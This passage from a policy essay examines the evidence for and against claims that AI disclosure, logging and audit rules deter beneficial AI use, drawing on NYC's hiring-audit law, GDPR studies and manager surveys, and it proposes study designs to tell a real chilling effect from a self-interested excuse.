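Colorado's replacement law includes several of these changes. It applies more narrowly, covering a tool only if it affects the outcome of an important decision, for instance by ranking applicants. It excludes spellcheckers, calculators and tools that only summarise information for a human reader, so people using ordinary office software don't need to worry about it. But if an employer receives 300 applications and reads only an AI's summary of each, the summaries could easily decide who gets an interview, and the employer may still be able to argue that the law doesn't apply.

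The Colorado law also contains something close to a safe harbour. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before taking action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Customers can't sue under the law, so an honest company has little to fear from a badly worded notice. But a careless company can wait for a warning before complying, and a person who lost a job in the meantime gets no compensation under this law.

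The grace period for fixing violations expires in 2030, but the duties remain, whereas an expiry date usually applies to the duties. This arrangement suits a chilling effect that should fade, because by then companies will have had three years to learn what the rule requires. An expiry date on the duties would suit a rule whose benefits are doubtful, but it does little for anyone who is afraid today, and the review is of little use unless somebody has collected evidence by then.

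xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. California could have addressed this by asking developers to send the details to a regulator and publish only an outline. But Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings. A report that only a regulator could read would not help her, but a public summary that names a dataset's source at least gives her somewhere to look.

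The Civil Justice Council relies on the lawyer who signs a document, which works well because a court can punish her for its errors. This approach would work less well for a hospital's sepsis alert, where a named doctor might have no way to check the software and would reasonably refuse responsibility for it. The doctor's legal risk would then replace the disclosure penalty as the reason to avoid a useful tool.

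A change to a rule helps only if it addresses what is deterring people. A size threshold spares a small lender the cost of a logging system, but it doesn't help a doctor who fears that her colleagues will think less of her. She might benefit from confidentiality, which wouldn't cover the lender's audit costs. When opponents of a rule predict a chilling effect without saying what people are afraid of, policymakers can't tell which of these changes would help, and may end up choosing between the whole rule and no rule.

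## What evidence would separate a real chilling effect from an excuse?

To show that an AI rule has a chilling effect, its opponents need evidence of four things:

- people use AI less than they would have without the rule (the counterfactual);
- at least some of the lost uses were beneficial;
- the rule caused the loss;
- people have not simply hidden their use, or switched to a tool or place that the rule doesn't cover.

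Suppose a trade group surveys shopkeepers a year after a disclosure rule takes effect and finds that 100 have dropped a chatbot. Perhaps 80 dropped it because it kept giving customers the wrong opening hours, and another 15 switched to a chatbot they haven't declared. The rule would then account for at most five of the 100.

### Which studies tested a disclosure duty?

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) provides the best causal evidence. It reports a randomised survey of 1,245 managers at American healthcare, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. Every manager read a paragraph about the benefits of AI. A comparison group then read about practical problems such as bias and safety, with no mention of the law, while the others read about one of several laws or regulators, chosen at random. The managers then said how many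 of their business processes would use AI in the following year, from none to ten or more.

One of the texts described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress. Managers read that companies would have to disclose their use of AI, how they had designed and trained it, and its effects on safety, bias and privacy. These managers planned 0.55 fewer uses of AI than the comparison group, or about 16% of the average of 3.4. Because the texts were assigned at random, the text probably caused the difference.

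But the managers reported only intentions, in a survey that took about seven minutes, and their companies did not have to act on the answers. The survey also doesn't show whether they would give up a harmless invoice sorter or a biased hiring tool. They did not plan to cut their total AI budgets. They planned to move money from staff training and ready-made software to developing an AI strategy, so some of the missing uses may only be postponed. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), reports that managers who read about regulation also cared more about safety, privacy and bias.

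Reminding managers of existing law, such as liability for negligence and discrimination, reduced their planned uses of AI at least as much as describing the new bill did. Dropping a disclosure duty would not remove their fear of existing law. Texts about the regulator of a manager's own industry had no significant effect overall, even though the healthcare text described products that need approval before sale.

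Planned AI use fell most clearly at companies with revenue below $10 million. The bill covered companies with receipts of at least $50 million or personal data on more than a million consumers, so it would have exempted most of these smaller companies. If their managers didn't know that, a sentence about the threshold might have reassured many of them.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied what people did under real disclosure duties, using data from 5,114 academic journals and more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies allowed AI if authors disclosed it. The study estimated the amount of AI-written text from patterns in the wording and found that it grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies.

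This is the best evidence against a large chilling effect from disclosure, but authors mostly ignored the rule it comes from. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 that He and Bu could read in full, only 76 disclosed AI help with writing. They estimated that AI use in early 2025 was about 40 times the disclosure rate. A disclosure duty with real penalties might deter more people from using AI.

He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers they studied. And their method can't distinguish a polished paragraph from a paper that a chatbot wrote. If a policy scared careful authors away from AI while careless ones used it more, total AI use might not change.

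The number of declarations also depends on how an organisation asks for them. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found declarations in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a language-technology conference that uses a checklist. Both shares are far higher than in the journals He and Bu studied. But 95 of the ICLR submissions contained the same statement, so even if every court filing came with a declaration, the court might learn little about how lawyers had used AI.

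*How to Disclose?* (2026) measured the effect of disclosing AI use with real money at stake, on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which began requiring disclosure in August 2023. Projects that disclosed AI use were less successful than similar projects that did not. This penalty gives creators a reason to avoid AI or to hide it, but the study did not count how many stopped using it. Some creators of projects classed as AI-free may have hidden their use, which would make the true penalty larger than the estimate.

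### What do studies of other regulation add?

People on both sides also cite research on laws unrelated to disclosing, logging or auditing AI. The most convincing of these studies uses French employment law, which requires companies to set up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties, once they reach 50 employees. Vereckey's *Does regulation hurt innovation?* describes how Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied 182,348 French companies from 1994 to 2007. They found that companies just below 50 employees produced fewer patented inventions, as they would if they were afraid to grow.

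The dip in innovation just below 50 employees is good evidence that the duties caused it. The broader estimate, that such regulation reduces innovation by about 5.4%, depends more on the economic model. Like the Sarbanes-Oxley studies, this one is a warning about sudden size thresholds. But a works council costs far more than an AI declaration. Some companies near the threshold also bought digital technology instead of hiring people, so a rule of this kind could increase the use of AI.

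Research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is closer to the subject but harder to interpret. According to Silicon Continent, Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the market. Some of those apps may have been useful, and others may have made money by selling their users' locations, which the law's supporters would be glad to stop, but a count of apps doesn't show how many were of each kind.

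Medical research provides a clearer example of a lost benefit. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which clinical trials under the GDPR covered fewer diseases, took longer and were less likely to finish. Opponents of an AI rule would have a much stronger case if they could identify similar losses.

Other GDPR studies found that investors and inventors shifted some of their activity. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the law took effect in May 2018. Investors favoured companies closer to home, and more often joined deals led by Europeans, which offset part of the decline. *Data-Biased Innovation* found that inventors with more exposure to the EU market filed fewer patents for AI that needs a lot of data, and more for AI that needs less. A researcher who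 counted only the patents for data-intensive AI would mistake this shift for an overall decline.

Studies that compare whole countries are the weakest evidence here, although two popular numbers come from them. The first is from *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025), which counted US AI patents from inventors in 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. After 2011, EU countries produced 10.8% fewer of these patents a year than expected from the earlier gap between them and other countries.

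Yoon and colleagues chose 2011 because they regard it as the year the EU announced the GDPR, although the law did not apply until 2018. They also found an effect with 2016 and 2018 as starting dates, but a gap that was widening for some other reason could produce the same pattern. Europe had a debt crisis after 2011, for example, while AI research was booming in the United States and China. Patent counts also measure invention rather than use, so they would not change if a hospital switched off a useful alert.

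The second popular figure supports the case for regulation. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), published by the London School of Economics, attributes only 1.7% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. But the paper uses a general index of how strictly countries regulate markets for goods and services, not a measure of AI duties. Its percentages for all six causes also add up to about 155%, so the 1.7% can't be read as a share of the total gap.

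Tomić and Dragičević also found that AI patents grew faster in the EU than in the United States around the time of the AI Act (98% compared with 79%). They dated the Act to 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and their post-Act data covered only that year. The Act did not yet require anyone to log or disclose anything, so neither this comparison nor the 10.8% figure can show whether its duties are harmful.

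In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) argue that uncertainty about rules hurts companies more than the rules themselves do. They cite a study in which the first medical device of a new type took about a third longer to get American approval than later ones did, and clear guidance shortened the delay. This supports Tomkowitz's complaint about unwritten standards. But a new rule usually brings some uncertainty, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Part of the essay's evidence also concerns subjects as distant as monetary policy.

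Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also point out that researchers can only study companies that survived. *Regulation and Innovation*, a review of the evidence by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, concludes that the effects of regulation vary with the type of rule, the size of the company and the industry. Policymakers therefore shouldn't take a percentage estimated for French labour law or European privacy law and apply it to an AI audit.

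### Why is a missing audit hard to interpret?

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits of AI tools, shows how easily people can misread low compliance. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these audits at 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

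The evidence doesn't show that the law frightened the other 373 employers away from AI, as an opponent could claim, or that they were breaking it, as a supporter could claim. An employer without a visible audit may never have used an automated hiring tool, may not have heard of the law, or may still have been looking for an auditor. It may have put its report where the students couldn't find it, or decided that its tool was exempt. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives its score enough weight, so two employers can use identical software when only one of them needs an audit.

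Wright and colleagues also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers also avoided the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

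These accounts are the most direct evidence that an audit duty made companies give up AI. They describe a chilling effect only if the employers dropped fair tools rather than ones they expected an audit to show were biased.

There is also evidence that some employers hid poor results. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that level. Employers with poor results had a good reason to hide them, since a rejected applicant could use the report in a lawsuit.

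The city did little to find out what employers were doing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

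*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later found 116 public audits, but a higher count could come from better compliance, wider use of the tools or a more thorough search. By November 2026 the city agency had become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). If that extends to hiring tools, researchers could ask employers which tools they use and ask the same employers again a year later, instead of counting the audits on their websites.

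### How could researchers test a rule on court declarations?

A much better study is possible because courts have adopted AI declarations at different times and many have not adopted them. Researchers could randomly sample filings from courts with and without the declarations, before and after the rules began, and estimate how many lawyers had used AI.

Suppose the share of AI-assisted filings rises from 20% to 30% in courts that adopt a rule, and from 20% to 36% in courts that don't. The estimated effect of the rule is

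(30 − 20) − (36 − 20) = −6 percentage points

Without the rule, the courts that adopted it would presumably have reached 36% too, so their AI use is a sixth lower than it would have been. Someone who looked only at those courts would see AI use growing by half and might conclude that the rule had deterred nobody.

This method assumes that AI use would have grown equally in both groups without the rules. Researchers can check whether it grew equally before the rules began. The different starting dates also help. If AI use falls behind in one court in March and in another in October, each time just after that court's rule begins, a single event such as the release of a new chatbot is an unlikely cause. Researchers should compare each court with courts that don't have a rule yet, because lawyers in a court that adopted one six months ago may still be adjusting.

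The study would have to be large. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −11 to −1 points with 1,000 filings from each group in each period, and from about −8 to −4 points with 10,000. The true uncertainty would be greater because filings in the same court tend to resemble each other. Adding courts would therefore help more than adding filings from the same few.

A six-point fall in AI use could still be the deterrence the rule intended, so the researchers would also have to check the citations. Suppose that 360 of every 1,000 filings in courts without a rule used AI, and 36 of those cited an invented case. In courts with a rule, 300 used AI and 15 of those cited one. The rule would then have prevented 21 filings with invented citations, but it would also have reduced AI-assisted filings with genuine citations by 39, from 324 to 285.

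Even that may understate the chilling effect. If ten careless lawyers kept using AI but started checking their citations, their filings are now among the 285 sound ones, and 49 careful lawyers must have stopped using AI. The table shows the pattern to expect if only one response occurs.

| Response to the rule | AI use, compared with similar courts | Declarations | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
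| Chilling effect | Falls among careful users | Close to the number of remaining users | Little change |
| Intended deterrence | Falls among careless users | Close to the number of remaining users | Fall |
| Concealment | No change | Far fewer than the number of users | No change |
| Improved care | No change | Close to the number of users | Fall |

Real courts will see a mixture, and a count of declarations alone, like Canada's, can't show how much of each response there is.

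Open-source software would suit a similar study. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies in popular projects and found that 137 (48.8%) required contributors to disclose AI use. Many projects keep a dated public history of their policies and of every contribution, so researchers could avoid He and Bu's problem of not knowing when each policy began.

### What could make the court study wrong?

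Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the AI-assisted filings and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then flag 27.5% of filings in courts with a rule and 32% in courts without one, a difference of 4.5 points instead of six. If researchers know the two error rates, they can correct for this:

−4.5 ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = −6

The correction fails if the rule changes how lawyers write. Suppose the rule deters nobody, so the true share of AI-assisted filings is 36% in both groups. But lawyers who want to avoid declaring AI use rewrite its sentences, and the detector now catches only 60% of AI-assisted filings in courts with a rule. It would flag 24.8% of filings there and 32% elsewhere. Researchers would report a chilling effect of more than seven points, even though lawyers had only hidden their AI use, not reduced it.

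They could guard against this by asking lawyers about AI use in a way that protects anyone who admits it. Each lawyer privately tosses a coin before being asked whether she used AI in her last filing. She answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but if 65% of lawyers give that answer, about 50 points come from the coin. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of lawyers used AI. The coin adds noise, so this method needs a bigger survey than a direct question would.

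As a further check, companies that sell legal software could report how many lawyers in each district use their drafting tools, without revealing what anyone wrote. A drop in users at one company might only mean that lawyers had switched to a rival, so researchers would need figures from several.

A rule's effect is also harder to isolate when a court adopts the rule after a scandal. Suppose a judge sanctions a local lawyer in June for citing six invented cases, and the court adopts a declaration rule in July. Other lawyers may use AI less that summer because of the sanction. If AI use fell by six points and the scandal alone accounted for four, the rule would be responsible for only two. Invented citations would probably fall even without the rule, because more ordinary months tend to follow unusually bad ones, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that fall to the rule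 too.

Conversely, if courts adopt rules because AI use is growing especially fast among their lawyers, that growth could hide a real chill.

Comparing courts that adopted a rule after a scandal with courts that had a similar scandal but adopted no rule would reduce the problem. Comparing judges in the same American courthouse would be better. Federal trial courts generally assign cases to judges at random, and some judges have their own orders on AI while their colleagues don't. The same lawyers, after the same scandal, would be writing for both kinds of judge. The comparison might still miss part of the effect, because a lawyer who gives up AI for one strict judge may stop using it for all of them.

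### What would suggest that the argument is an excuse?

Policymakers usually have to decide before anyone has done such a study. They can still learn something from how an opponent makes the argument.

An honest opponent of a rule should be able to name the use it would deter. The Institute for Justice did so with its example of a careful lawyer, while Tomkowitz and xAI spoke only in general terms.

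Opponents should also say how large they expect the effect to be, because a prediction that "adoption will fall" is hard to disprove. If the Chamber of Commerce predicted that 5% of New York's small businesses would drop a chatbot within a year, a survey could show whether it was right. A city could ask for such forecasts before a rule takes effect and publish them with the results.

Another test is to offer a narrower rule that protects the use the opponent named. Both the Institute for Justice and Tomkowitz proposed one themselves. If a software company complains that small clinics can't afford an audit, and still objects when the rule exempts them, the company probably has another reason. Policymakers should check the wording of any narrower rule an opponent proposes, though, since a company can offer one that covers nothing it sells.

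Inconsistency is another warning sign. The US health department, for example, asked supporters of model cards for better evidence than it offered itself. Similarly, a company might argue that people will stop confiding in its chatbot if it keeps records for a regulator, while it stores the same conversations to train its next model. The company may have a good explanation, since people can fear a regulator reading their conversations more than the company doing so, but it should have to provide one.

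Some of the best evidence, such as OpenAI's figures on how people used ChatGPT after the order to keep deleted chats, is available only to the company making the claim. A company worried about revealing secrets could show such figures to a regulator in confidence. If it refuses even that, policymakers have reason to doubt what it says about its users.

Finally, policymakers can look at an opponent's record. Few forecasts about AI rules have had a fair test, because many of the rules never took effect, but policymakers can already check whether opponents report existing evidence accurately. *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, by Leroe-Munoz, a senior official of the Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, presents the 10.8% figure as the result of seven years under the GDPR, but the data end in 2019, less than two years after the law took effect. It also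 says that AI innovation "decreased by more than 10 percent", when the study found that EU countries had fallen behind others, which can happen even while their own patents increase.

Failing one of these tests doesn't prove that an argument is an excuse. A small clinic may be right even if it has no usage data and no record of forecasts. Policymakers can fairly expect more evidence from a large company or a national lobby.

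### Can a self-interested warning be true?

Arguments of this kind are much older than AI. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to reforms such as wider voting rights and the welfare state. He found that opponents kept making three arguments: that a reform would make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger something valuable that society already had (jeopardy).

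The chilling-effect argument is mostly a jeopardy argument, in which critics warn that a rule will deprive society of useful technology. It can also be a perversity argument, as when critics say that a disclosure duty will lead lawyers to hide their AI use. The prediction that everyone will ignore the rule is a futility argument. It is consistent with a chilling effect only if the two predictions concern different people, because a rule can't deter people who ignore it.

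Hirschman's book is a good reason to be suspicious of an argument that people make against almost every reform, but it can't show that the argument is wrong in a particular case. For example, heart surgeons had an obvious interest in opposing public report cards, yet there is good evidence that the report cards made some of them turn away very sick patients.

A self-interested warning may simply carry little information. Suppose policymakers think there is a 30% chance that a proposed rule would have a serious chilling effect. A lobby group warns of one for 90% of the rules that would have it, and for 80% of those that wouldn't. After hearing the warning, policymakers should raise their estimate only to

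(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 33%

Suppose the group also finds a clinic that has already dropped a harmless tool and is willing to explain why. If the group could find such a clinic for 60% of the harmful rules but only 10% of the others, the same calculation gives a 72% chance that this rule is harmful. The group's motives haven't changed, but this evidence would be harder to find if its warning were false.

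### Do supporters of AI rules pass the same tests?

People who deny that a rule will have any chilling effect often have interests of their own. A politician may want credit for the rule, and an auditing firm may want the work. Hirschman also wrote a chapter on reformers, describing their habit of assuming that a new reform will always strengthen earlier ones and of warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts.

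The claims by Speaker Menin and WEDI that oversight builds trust in AI would do no better on these tests than the Chamber's warning. Tomić and Dragičević have data, but they overstate their findings when they describe the AI Act as one of three packages that did not suppress innovation, because their data stop before the Act's main duties began.

A supporter who is confident that a logging duty will deter nobody could name the result that would change her mind. She might agree to narrowing the duty if more than 3% of small clinics drop a safe tool because of it. She should also accept a milder rule if it prevents as much harm, just as an opponent should accept one that protects the use he named.

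Regulators could also collect evidence. The New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 could confidentially ask a random sample of employers which hiring tools they used before the law and which they use now. The agency would have to promise not to use the answers to punish them, because otherwise employers who were breaking the law would have good reason to say they had stopped using the tools.
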